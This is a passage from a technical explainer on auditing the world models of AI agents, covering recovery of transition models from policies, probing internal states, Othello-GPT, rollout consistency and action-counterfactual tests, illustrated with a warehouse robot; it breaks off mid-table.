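Baltieri and colleagues use a hidden bit to show how large the difference can be. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it alone. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. If readings are wrong 20% of the time, one reading gives 80% confidence in the bit's value, two agreeing readings give 94%, and three give 98.5%. An agent could leave the bit alone forever, so a model that covers every action sequence needs infinitely many states. But this controller always resets the bit after leaving it alone once or twice, so the joint model of the controller and its environment needs only five states.

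An environment model restricted to the actions this controller takes needs six states, one of which is a "sink" for every unsupported question. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model, though it does not necessarily determine the unrestricted one.

A trained network normally has no such sink. Given a sequence of actions unlike anything in its training data, the robot's transition model will still produce a distance, which may look as precise as any other. The route planner uses such predictions whenever it evaluates a route that the robot seldom takes, which is the reason for testing random actions as well as ordinary routes. A model that passes only on ordinary routes may be good enough to predict the robot's habits but not to compare alternatives to them. The mathematics concerns ideal, minimal models, and Baltieri and colleagues leave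 applying it to trained systems for future work.

### Agents with no visible world model

Some agents have no separate transition model to map, only a policy that turns observations and goals into actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable policy of this kind still determines an approximate transition model, which one can recover by asking the agent to choose between goals.

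The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules and at least two actions, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals, its probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. The number $n$ is the goal depth, and $\delta$ limits the agent's regret, which is its shortfall relative to the best policy. The proof uses only a small subset of these goals.

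To estimate the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the auditor offers the agent a compound goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- take action $a$ at the start, then try $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N$ times and reach $s'$ at most $k$ times;
- take a different action $b$ at the start, then make the same $N$ attempts and reach $s'$ more than $k$ times.

The agent's first action shows which alternative it has chosen. The auditor repeats the question with increasing values of $k$. As $k$ grows, the better choice changes from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$". A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is close to $N$ times the transition probability.

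Suppose the robot can see all of a small test area, where driving forward onto a ramp gets it to the top 80% of the time. The auditor asks about ten attempts. For $k=7$, "more than 7" succeeds with probability 0.678 and "at most 7" with probability 0.322. For $k=8$, the probabilities are 0.376 and 0.624, so a perfect agent switches to "at most" at $k=8$. An agent that always achieves at least 90% of the best probability must switch there too, because the wrong choice at either value of $k$ falls far below that threshold. Dividing 8 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.8. Richens and colleagues' published algorithm subtracts a half from 8 first, which gives 0.75.

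Writing $P$ for the true probability and $\hat P$ for the estimate, they state the error bound as

$$
|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .
$$

$N$ attempts correspond to a goal depth of $n = 2N+1$, so ten attempts give $n=21$. For a perfect agent on the ramp, the bound is 0.126 after ten attempts and 0.04 after 100. If the agent achieves only half the best probability, the bound after 100 attempts is still 0.057, so a long horizon can make up for many failures.

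The bound is much less reassuring for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, it allows an error of 0.031 with ten attempts, about three times the probability. A competent agent need not have learned that a person occasionally steps out from behind a rack, even though a safety auditor would ask about this sort of transition.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience and then queried their policies. For goals built from ten attempts, the mean error fell from 0.171 with the least experience to 0.066 with the most. Longer goals reduced it to 0.031 for the most experienced agents but only to 0.155 for the least experienced, since querying can't recover knowledge the agent lacks. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's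 guarantee didn't apply to them, but the method worked well on average. The experiment supports the recovery method, but it doesn't show that agents built without a model acquire one, because these agents contained an explicit model, which the algorithm couldn't access.

An auditor may care more about the agent's mistaken beliefs than about the true environment. The same algorithm recovers those beliefs if the auditor assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, but this presupposes that the agent has a model.

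An agent does not need a world model to achieve goals that it must reach in a single step. Richens and colleagues prove this by considering an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so they cannot be inferred from the agent's choices. A thermostat, for example, can control the temperature without predicting anything, by switching the heating on below a set point and off above it (Nayebi, 2026, *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*).

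### Predictions as bets

The warehouse robot cannot see the pallet behind the rack, so it doesn't satisfy the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, who left partial observation as an open question. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses that question. It also allows agents that choose at random and that do badly on some tasks, provided their average regret is low.

The method turns each prediction into a bet. The auditor specifies a sequence of actions and an outcome, such as "drive into aisle 3 and meet the pallet", and the agent bets for or against the outcome before the actions take place. Let $p$ be the probability of the outcome given the agent's history, $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ its distance from a coin flip, and $w$ the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. The regret, as a fraction of the best achievable success, is

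$$
\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.
$$

For a pallet that blocks the aisle with probability 0.8, $m$ is 0.3 and the regret is $0.75w$. If the robot's regret here is 0.03, it makes the worse bet only 4% of the time.

The same calculation shows when a robot needs memory. Suppose the robot saw a pallet in aisle 3 in one case and a clear aisle in another, and now sees identical shelving in both. The probability that the aisle is blocked is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If the robot's memory is the same in both, it must bet "blocked" with the same probability $q$. Its regret is then $0.75(1-q)$ in one case and $0.75q$ in the other, which averages 0.375 for any $q$. By Nayebi's general theorem, an average regret of 0.0375 on such pairs would mean that the robot's memory is the same for both cases in at most 10% of them. The tests have to include both kinds of case, because if nearly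 every aisle were blocked, a robot with no memory could do well by always betting "blocked".

Even perfect bets do not reveal exact probabilities, because an agent should bet "blocked" whether the probability $p$ is 0.6 or 0.8. Nayebi therefore adds threshold bets, in which the agent chooses between betting on the outcome and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. The share of lotteries that the agent turns down gives an estimate of $p$. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and average regret $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error is at most $2\bar\delta + 1/(4K^2)$. With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05, but an average regret of only 0.01 raises this bound to 0.15.

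The robot's choice at the junction works much like a threshold bet. An auditor could vary the length of the detour, find where the choice changes, and work out $p$ from the expected time of $40 + 80p$ seconds through aisle 3. But if the reward predictor also adds 30 seconds, as in the earlier case of masking, a robot whose state implies $p = 0.1$ would switch at 78 seconds instead of 48, and the auditor would infer $p = 0.475$. The auditor therefore can't separate a fault in the state from a fault in the reward predictor using behaviour alone.

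Averages also make the guarantee looser. In a fully observed environment, with 100 attempts and a regret of 0.03, Nayebi's bound on the average error in the transition probabilities is about 0.2 at best, plus a term that shrinks with the number of attempts. The bound of Richens and colleagues, which requires that level of competence on every goal, is about 0.05. With partial observation, even a competent agent may be unable to identify the true hidden dynamics, because different dynamics can produce the same observations. Nayebi's theorems require it to preserve the information that decides the tested bets.

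### What a recoverable model leaves open

Suppose two robots choose the same action in every situation. One uses a single shared state to detect obstacles, remember them and choose routes. The other uses a separate network for each function, and each network keeps its own record of a pallet. The algorithm of Richens and colleagues takes only the policy as input, so it recovers the same transition probabilities from both robots. But only the first robot has a shared state where a single fault could remove the pallet from all three functions. Recovering a world model from an agent's policy is therefore no evidence that its functions will fail together.

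Nayebi's definition is equally broad, since it counts "any internal mechanism" sufficient to determine the probabilities of the tested outcomes. Another of the theorems implies that if two agents perform almost perfectly on the same tests and store nothing beyond what the tests require, their memories must be convertible into each other. The conversion can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, one agent might store the pallet's position in a few numbers while the other spreads it across hundreds.

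Recovering a model from a policy also does not establish that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, though they cite evidence of planning inside some agents built without an explicit model. Their method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. An agent with an accurate model but a poor planner may fail the compound goals, so its choices would show little of what it has learned. A probe trained on its internal state might still find that information. The policy-based method is better when the developer keeps the agent's weights private, because it needs only the agent's answers.

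## Reading what the internal state contains

The audit query is how far away the hidden pallet will be in ten steps. Before testing the prediction, an auditor has to check whether the robot's state contains the pallet's present distance, because the transition model starts only from that state. No single entry of the state is likely to show the distance. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (Peper, Mao et al., 2025) points out that deep networks spread each feature over several entries. The auditor therefore trains a probe, a small model that learns to read a known quantity from the state. The world model stays frozen, so training the probe can't add anything to the state.

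### The probing procedure

The auditor first collects internal states together with the true answers. The robot drives around a test area while ceiling cameras measure the pallet's distance at every step. The pallet's position should vary from run to run. The auditor saves the memory vector $h$, the sampled $z$ and the distribution from which $z$ was drawn, because the choice between them matters. This step is easy in a simulator, which provides the true state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for each of their tasks, using random actions with occasional energetic bursts to cover a wide range of positions and speeds.

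The auditor then sets aside complete runs for testing, typically 20% of them. Suppose 200 runs of 100 steps give 20,000 states but only 200 pallet placements. Neighbouring states within a run are almost identical, so if the auditor shuffled all the states before splitting them, nearly every test state would have a close neighbour in the training set, and a flexible probe could score well by recognising the run. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, also calculates uncertainty from whole families of related runs instead of counting every state as new evidence.

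A linear probe comes first. It multiplies each entry of the state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat d = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n + b .$$

Here $\hat d$ is the estimated distance, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the entries of the state, and training sets the weights and the constant $b$. The auditor then trains a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, on the same data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's probe has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units. The auditor should choose the size of the probes and the passing score before seeing any test results.

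A probe's score means little without something to compare it with. Four comparisons cover most of the alternative explanations:

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A probe trained on shuffled labels, so that each state gets the distance from some other moment | How large the error is when the probe has learned nothing useful |
| A probe on an untrained copy of the network | How much gets through without any learning |
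| A probe on simple inputs, such as the last distance seen and the robot's own movement since then | How much of the answer requires no world model |
| Probes of several sizes | How far the score depends on computation inside the probe |

The third comparison often changes the conclusion. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models trained on the Atari game Breakout: IRIS, which predicts images as sequences of discrete tokens, and DIAMOND, which generates them by gradually removing noise. Linear probes for the paddle's position scored above 0.999 out of 1 on both models. But a linear probe on the raw pixels scored 0.9989, so the models' high scores are almost no evidence of what they had learned.

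For the ball's horizontal position, the raw-pixel probe scored −1.31, far below the 0.85 for IRIS. The ball is visible in the image, but a score below zero is worse than always guessing the average, so the pixel probe had probably overfitted to thousands of pixel values. This makes the gap less impressive, and a stronger probe on the pixels would have been a fairer baseline.

### What the scores mean

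The usual score is $R^2$, which compares the probe's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (d_i - \hat d_i)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2} .$$

Suppose the hidden pallet's true distances $d_i$ at five test moments are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 metres, with an average $\bar d$ of 6, and the probe's estimates $\hat d_i$ are 3, 4, 5, 8 and 11. The squared errors add up to 3. Guessing the average every time would make that sum 40, so $R^2 = 1 - 3/40 = 0.925$.

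Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider report a normalised error instead. They divide the probe's mean absolute error by that of a control trained on shuffled labels. In the example, the probe misses by 0.6 metres on average. A control that learned only to predict the average label would miss by 2.4 metres, so the normalised error is 25%. A normalised error of 100% means the probe does no better than the control.

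Both measures depend on how much the distance varies in the test data. If the true distances were 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 metres and the probe made the same errors, $R^2$ would fall to −0.2 and the normalised error would rise to 100%, although the probe would still miss by 0.6 metres on average. An auditor should therefore also report the error in metres and compare it with the accuracy the decision requires. Even in the example with an $R^2$ of 0.925, three of the five estimates miss by more than half a metre, the auditor's limit for ordinary routes.

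Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simple inputs, chosen in advance, already predict. The ceiling is the best that anyone could do with everything the model has received. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}} .$$

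For the pallet, the floor might be an $R^2$ of 0.7, reached by assuming that the pallet stays where the robot last saw it. A good model could do better if the robot had seen a worker walking towards the pallet, but the robot sees no sign of some movements, so the ceiling is below 1. If the ceiling is 0.9, a probe score of 0.8 is halfway between the floor and the ceiling.

In Garg's own experiment, small transformers had to combine the results of several studies without knowing how much the true effects varied between them. When the test data changed, the probe's $R^2$ for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information, not because the representation was worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. Garg could calculate the ceiling exactly because he had designed the task. In a warehouse it would be an estimate,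 and an estimate that was too low would make the model look better than it is.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

Maes and colleagues use linear probes to test whether a quantity is directly accessible in the state, and nonlinear probes to test whether it is present in a more entangled form. A linear probe can miss a quantity that the state fully determines. Suppose the robot's state stores the pallet's position as two coordinates, with the robot at the origin. Pallets at (3, 4) and (−3, −4) are both 5 metres away. A linear probe for distance that is correct for both must also give 5 metres for a pallet halfway between them, at (0, 0), where the true distance is zero.

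Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider produced the same effect deliberately by passing the true state of a simulated system through an invertible nonlinear function. This preserved all the information in the state, but linear probes did poorly while nonlinear probes still recovered it. The effect also occurs in trained models. When Zhang probed one of DIAMOND's later layers for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, the linear probe scored −0.27 and the nonlinear probe 0.91. In Pong, the linear probe for ball position at the same layer scored 0.95, so a probe that works on a layer in one game may fail in another.

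Linear and nonlinear probes can rank models differently. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a change to training that lowered linear probe scores but raised nonlinear ones on Two-Room, a simulated navigation task.

A nonlinear probe has the opposite weakness, because it can compute something that no other part of the agent computes. Given the pallet's coordinates, it can learn to calculate the distance, but this doesn't show that the distance is available to the planner. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the safest conclusion is that the state contains enough information to determine the answer.

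If both fail, the model may still encode the quantity. The probe may be too small, or the information may be spread over several time steps. LeWorldModel encodes each image separately, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider allowed for the second possibility by giving an additional probe three consecutive vectors.

### Positions and velocities in three agents

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied this procedure to DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated control tasks. In Pendulum and CartPole, the agent must swing a pole upright, which it does in CartPole by moving a cart. In Reacher, it must bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. They trained each model with four random seeds, once with images as input and once with the simulator's true state.

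The nonlinear probes recovered positions and angles with errors of 0–7% of the shuffled control in most conditions, and it made little difference whether the model had learned from images or true states. Velocities were harder, with errors of 3–22%, and the models trained on images did clearly worse. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider investigated the reason on CartPole, where they varied what the image-based models received. The table gives velocity errors as percentages of the shuffled control:

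| Model | True state | Images | Images plus true velocity | One image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 8.1 | not tested |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 130.6 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.7 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 130.4 |

A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving. When TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel received only one image at a time, the velocity probes did worse than the shuffled control. This is a useful check that a nonlinear probe could not produce the velocity when the input lacked it. Supplying the true velocity reduced the error to 1–2% in these two models. It made little difference in DreamerV3, even though the encoder received the velocity, so an auditor may not be able to read information from the state even when the model was given it.

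A small percentage error can still be too large for the task. On CartPole, LeWorldModel's position error was slightly above 1% when it learned from images, and the agent failed. When it learned from an artificially distorted version of the true state instead, the error was about 0.5% and the agent succeeded. Errors in velocity may also have contributed to the failure.

The velocity results are more relevant to the warehouse robot than the position results. The images in these tasks always show the pole, the cart or the arm, so a model can get their positions from the current image. To estimate velocity, it needs information from more than one moment, just as the robot needs earlier images to keep track of a pallet behind a rack. However, none of the three tasks hides an object for twenty steps, and all are simple and deterministic.

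### Which part of DreamerV3's state to read

An auditor also has to decide which numbers to give the probe. DreamerV3's encoder computes a score, called a logit, for each possible value of $z$. DreamerV3 then converts these logits into probabilities and draws $z$ from them.

Vakalis tested six versions of the state at four checkpoints of DreamerV3, using linear probes and pass thresholds fixed in advance. Each test used 2,048 starting states from 64 families of environments, and the probe had to recover the current values of two task quantities.

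| What the probe read | Checkpoints passed, out of four |
|---|---|
| Logits of the posterior, centred | 4 |
| Probabilities of the posterior | 2 |
| The sampled $z$ | 0 |
| The most likely $z$ | 0 |
| The memory vector $h$ | 0 |
| $h$ and the sampled $z$ together | 0 |

The sample failed because one draw doesn't show that the chance of a blocked aisle is 80%. Vakalis tried averaging up to 1,024 draws in a separate set of four runs. The estimates improved, but no number of draws tested was enough for both quantities in every run. DreamerV3 computes $h$ before the current image arrives, which may be why $h$ failed.

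But these failures don't prove that the information is absent. One can recover the logits from the probabilities, apart from a constant, so the two contain practically the same information. A linear probe can still succeed on one and fail on the other. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly equal, but the corresponding logits for a yes-or-no variable differ by 2.3. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider may have been able to read positions so accurately from DreamerV3 because they combined $h$ with the probabilities and used a nonlinear probe, though their tasks and criteria were also different.

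The result complicates auditing because a quantity is easiest to find in the logits, but the actor and transition model read $h$ and the sampled $z$ instead. Finding the pallet in the logits shows that the encoder registered it, but the auditor still has to check how much of that information reaches the actor. A report on a probe should therefore name the exact part of the state that the probe read.

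### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of probes to find a world model is on Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a disc can change colour many times. Othello-GPT learned to produce legal moves without receiving the rules or seeing a board. Li and colleagues used probes to test whether it had learned superficial patterns in the lists or kept track of the board.

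Li and colleagues trained probes to read the content of each board square from the model's activations. Garg reports that on the model version trained on synthetic games, nonlinear probes achieved 88–98% accuracy and linear probes only 76–79%. These results left open the possibility that the probes were computing the board themselves, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's activations to flip a disc on its internal board, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one, which could not have happened if the board existed only in the probe.

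Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the choice of labels had caused much of the difficulty. Linear probes worked when discs were labelled "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the probes' accuracy exceeded 99% from the end of the fourth layer onwards. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's, so converting one label into the other requires combining the disc's colour with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Editing the internal state along the probes' directions also changed the predicted moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports the same pattern in chess-playing models.

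Garg retested the released model on 1,000 games in 2026 and added the missing baseline, which recorded which player had placed a disc on each square and how recently, but ignored flips. This baseline was right 80% of the time. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74%, so knowing who had played where would explain its success. A nonlinear probe reached 89%, closing 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. With "mine" and "yours", the linear probe reached 99% and closed 92% of the gap. These results still support the finding that Othello-GPT represents the board, but the linear result for black and white was never good evidence for it.

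The choice of labels also matters in the warehouse. A robot may represent the pallet's position relative to itself, and a linear probe for the pallet's position on the map could then fail. The auditor should try both kinds of position as labels.

### Three ways to misread a good score

If a probe computes a quantity itself, the auditor will wrongly conclude that the agent had computed it. Comparing probes of different sizes reduces this risk, and occasionally an auditor can do without a trained probe. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to sort numbers by swapping neighbours. They then compared the order of the numbers with the order of the model's attention weights, the internal values that determine how much each number counts. In the larger models trained on six numbers, 87% of pairs were in the right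 order, against 50% expected by chance. This comparison used no probe that could have computed the order itself. The method depends on knowing where to look, though, and few auditors will find the pallet's distance so easy to read from the internal state.

If the test data are too narrow, the probe can succeed by reading a different variable. For example, if the pallet always stands at the entrance to aisle 3, its distance from the robot can be calculated from the robot's position alone. The probe can then score almost perfectly even if the internal state contains no information about the pallet. Moving the pallet between runs exposes this error, as does testing the probe on pallets in aisles left out of its training data.

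A probe trained on narrow data can also fail on other data. Vakalis tested three TD-MPC2 models with a probe that had already qualified on separate data. The probe passed on states from the agent's normal behaviour but failed in all three models on states from random behaviour. Retraining it on the random-behaviour states would help show whether those states no longer contained the quantity it was trained to read, or whether the old probe could no longer read it.

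Finally, the quantity may be present without improving the agent's decisions. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four training methods on a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Linear probes recovered the state with an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90 for all four, but success rates ranged from 49% to 93%, so the probe scores couldn't be used to rank the methods. The probes did detect collapsed representations in a fifth model, which was trained without the term that prevents collapse. That model had an $R^2$ of −6.14 and succeeded 2% of the time.

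Maes and colleagues found the same problem on TwoRoom. LeWorldModel matched or beat a rival model, PLDM, on every probe but planned less well, and they suggested that the dynamics model or the planner was the cause. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction, also concluded that the representation wasn't the bottleneck. Its linear estimates of the agent's position correlated with the true position at about 0.997.

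For the warehouse robot, a probe might recover the pallet's distance to within ten centimetres while the planner still sends the robot into the aisle. The transition model might mispredict what happens next, or the planner might not use the part of the state that encodes the pallet's position. Probing the current state cannot distinguish these cases, because the probe's score would be the same in both.

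## Testing whether the model predicts the effects of actions

A state can describe the present correctly and still lead to a wrong prediction. Suppose a probe correctly reads from the robot's state that the pallet is 8 metres ahead. If the robot nearly always took the detour in training, the transition model may predict the usual distance of 12 metres after any action sequence, even one that would leave the robot 3 metres from the pallet.

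Training does little to prevent a model from responding weakly to its action input. The loss compares each prediction with what followed the recorded action, and the recording doesn't show what another action would have done from the same starting point. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a model can therefore reach a low prediction error while responding weakly to changes in the action. The model can also infer the next action from recent motion. A robot that is slowing down is probably about to turn, so the model can predict the turn without using its action input. This is a problem for planning because a planner has to compare different actions from the same state.

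### Faithfulness and latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let $s$ be the true state of the environment, $\mathbf f(s,a)$ the true next state after action $a$, and $\hat{\mathbf f}$ the learned transition model. Let $\mathbf r(s)$ be the internal state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state $s$. The conditions are

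$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat{\mathbf f}(\mathbf r(s), a) &= \mathbf r(\mathbf f(s,a)) && \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,\\
\mathbf r(s) &\neq \mathbf r(s') && \text{whenever } s \neq s'.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first condition means that taking a real step and encoding the result gives the same internal state as encoding the present and letting the model predict the step. The second means that different situations have different internal states. Without it, an encoder that left out pallets could pass, because its internal states would describe only the racks and the robot, and the transition model might predict those perfectly.

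Latent rollout consistency, or LRC, measures how closely a model meets the first condition. The auditor encodes the start of a recorded run and lets the transition model predict $H$ steps ahead, using the recorded actions but no new observations. The auditor then compares the predicted state $\hat z_{e,H}$ with $z_{e,H}$, the state that the encoder computes from the real observations up to that step. With $e$ numbering the runs and $\bar z_H$ the average encoded state, the score is

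$$
\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H}\rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H\rVert^2}.
$$

This is the $R^2$ used for probes, applied to whole internal states, so a score of 0% means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average state. DreamerV3's predictions are random draws, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 rollouts from each starting state.

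Consistency and reward often came apart in their experiments. These are some of the results on CartPole:

| Model and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
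| LeWorldModel, one image plus true velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

With image inputs, TD-MPC2's predictions 30 steps ahead were barely better than predicting the average state, yet its reward hardly changed. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on reward allows task-specific shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks contain predictive information that makes up for a poor transition model. LeWorldModel has no such networks and must plan with its rollouts. It still failed to swing the pole up despite a consistency of 94.4%, perhaps because the swing-up takes longer than 30 steps.

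*world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, found a similar pattern. It measured consistency over one second and averaged it across the three tasks. DreamerV3 scored 52.3% and TD-MPC2 15.5%, although both earned about 900 of a possible 1,000 points on CartPole. The group's own model scored 97.7% and did well on Pendulum and Reacher, but earned only 232 points on CartPole.

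Schmidt and colleagues also warn that a collapsed representation can get a high LRC because it is trivial to predict. They add a retrieval test, in which the model's prediction is used to pick out the encoding of the real future from 512 wrong ones. TD-MPC2 succeeded 12.1% of the time and their own model 70.7%.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used only three simple tasks and, in most comparisons, four seeds per condition. They present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and make no claim about all latent world models.

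### Faults in the transitions and faults in the encoder

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also ran CartPole with no learned model, to see how each measure responds to a known fault. The planner used the true simulator to try 50 random action sequences, carried out the first action of the best one and planned again. They then added noise to either the transitions or the encoder, at 15 levels from none to severe, with three runs at each level.

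| Where they added noise | Decoding the true state | LRC and reward |
|---|---|---|
| The transitions, with the true state as the representation | Perfect at every noise level | Fall together |
| The transitions, with the true state passed through an invertible nonlinear function | Poor for a linear probe even without noise, perfect for a nonlinear one | Fall together |
| The encoder, with exact transitions | Stays high | LRC collapses, while reward can stay high |

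In the first two cases, probes on the present state detected nothing while the agent got worse, so they can't replace a test of prediction. In the third case, the planner starts from a slightly wrong state, and the error grows over a 30-step rollout even though every predicted step is exact. The agent probably still earns reward because the planner gets a new observation after each action, before the error has much effect. A low LRC therefore doesn't show whether the encoder or the transition model is at fault, and it doesn't mean that the agent will fail.

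### Comparing actions from the same starting point

LRC tests only one action sequence from each start, so a model can score well by predicting what would have happened whatever the agent did. Suppose that driving straight on for ten steps would leave the pallet 5 metres from the robot, and turning would leave it 7 metres away. A model that predicts 8 and 10 metres has a mean squared error of 9, even though it gets the 2-metre difference between the actions exactly right. Another model predicts 7 and 5 metres, which lowers the error to 4 but wrongly implies that turning would leave the pallet closer than driving straight on.

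Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separate these two kinds of error. From one starting point they run $K$ action sequences, and write $z_j$ for the encoded real outcome of sequence $j$ and $p_j$ for the predicted one. With bars for averages over the sequences, the mean squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$
\frac1K\sum_j \lVert p_j - z_j\rVert^2 = \underbrace{\lVert \bar p - \bar z\rVert^2}_{\text{shared by all actions}} + \underbrace{\frac1K\sum_j \lVert (p_j-\bar p) - (z_j-\bar z)\rVert^2}_{\text{error in the differences between actions}}
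$$

The pallet model that predicts 8 and 10 metres has only the shared error, and the one that predicts 7 and 5 has only the error in the differences.

Min and colleagues tested four families of models on four simulated tasks, with 256 starting points per task and 300 action sequences from each. The shared error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations. They then replaced one part of each prediction with the correct values and used the result to rank the actions. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the differences led to better decisions than correcting the shared error, even though it left more total error. The reverse held in a separate study of LeWorldModel on two tasks, so the larger error isn't always harmless.

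An auditor has to check that an action had a visible effect before concluding that a model ignored it. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, copied the complete state of a soft-object simulator and ran each copy with a different action. In 41.5% of 3,000 comparisons, the objects moved differently but the resulting images were identical because the movements were too small to show. Given only a single pair of images, no model could learn to distinguish these outcomes.

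Subramanian then looked at the 579 comparisons with the most visible differences. Changing the action moved the model's prediction by about 7% of the distance between the encoded real outcomes in one training run and 15% in the other (Subramanian reports the squared values, 0.5% and 2.2%). The model still responded to its other input, the starting state. An equivalent random change to that state had a squared effect 190 times as large as changing the action in the first run and 53 times as large in the second. The fault therefore lay in how the model used actions, at least in these two runs.

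In a simulator, the auditor can restore the same starting state any number of times. In the warehouse, the auditor can put the robot and the pallet back on floor marks, but people may move differently the next time, so the auditor repeats each action sequence several times and compares the averages.

Repeated trials of each action show what usually follows it. *WhatIf* (2026) distinguishes this from a strict counterfactual, which is what another action would have led to given what actually happened. Suppose that in one warehouse a worker tosses a coin to decide which of two aisles to clear, and in another the worker tosses a coin to decide whether to clear both aisles or neither. Each aisle is clear half the time in both warehouses, so repeated trials of each route give the same averages. But if a robot has just met a blocked aisle, the other aisle would have been clear in the first warehouse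 and blocked in the second. An auditor investigating a particular accident needs the counterfactual, which a model that predicts each action's outcome separately does not supply.

### Operator error

Vakalis measures errors in quantities that matter to the task, such as speed, rather than errors in the whole internal state. In the coarser of two tests, the auditor trains a probe for each quantity, has the model predict the outcome of an action sequence, and applies the probes to the predicted state. The auditor then compares the results with the real outcome of the same actions and combines the errors for all the quantities into a single score, called the operator error.

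Vakalis computed this score for five published sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The models with larger operator errors earned less reward, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Their errors in predicting reward were small and nearly the same for all five, so those errors didn't show which models would do poorly. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, was among the best at predicting reward, but it had the worst operator error and the reward it earned collapsed.

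Five models is a very small sample. At that size, a rank correlation of −0.90 means the two rankings are exact opposites except for one swapped pair of neighbours. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur one time in twelve. The models also share a training recipe. Vakalis treats the result as a warning sign, not as a rule for choosing models.

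On the same task, Vakalis compared TD-MPC2, which learns from reward, with three LeWorldModel runs trained without reward. LeWorldModel's operator error averaged 0.384, compared with 0.840 for TD-MPC2. The gap remained both with a nonlinear probe and when the comparison was limited to quantities the probes could read well from both models. Training on the task had not made TD-MPC2 better at predicting how actions change task quantities. However, the comparison included only one single-task TD-MPC2 model, and the two kinds of model received different inputs.

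### The matched-intervention audit

Operator error can't show whether the state lacked the information or the transition model changed it wrongly. Vakalis's finer test distinguishes these failures with three checks, done in order, with the audit query, probe and pass thresholds fixed beforehand.

| Check | What the auditor does | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Reads the query from the encoded real starting states | The auditor can't judge the model's predictions, because the probe can't find the quantity even in the present |
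| Real effect | Carries out different actions from the same start and applies the probe to the encoded real endpoints | The auditor can't judge the predictions, because the probe can't detect what the actions really did |
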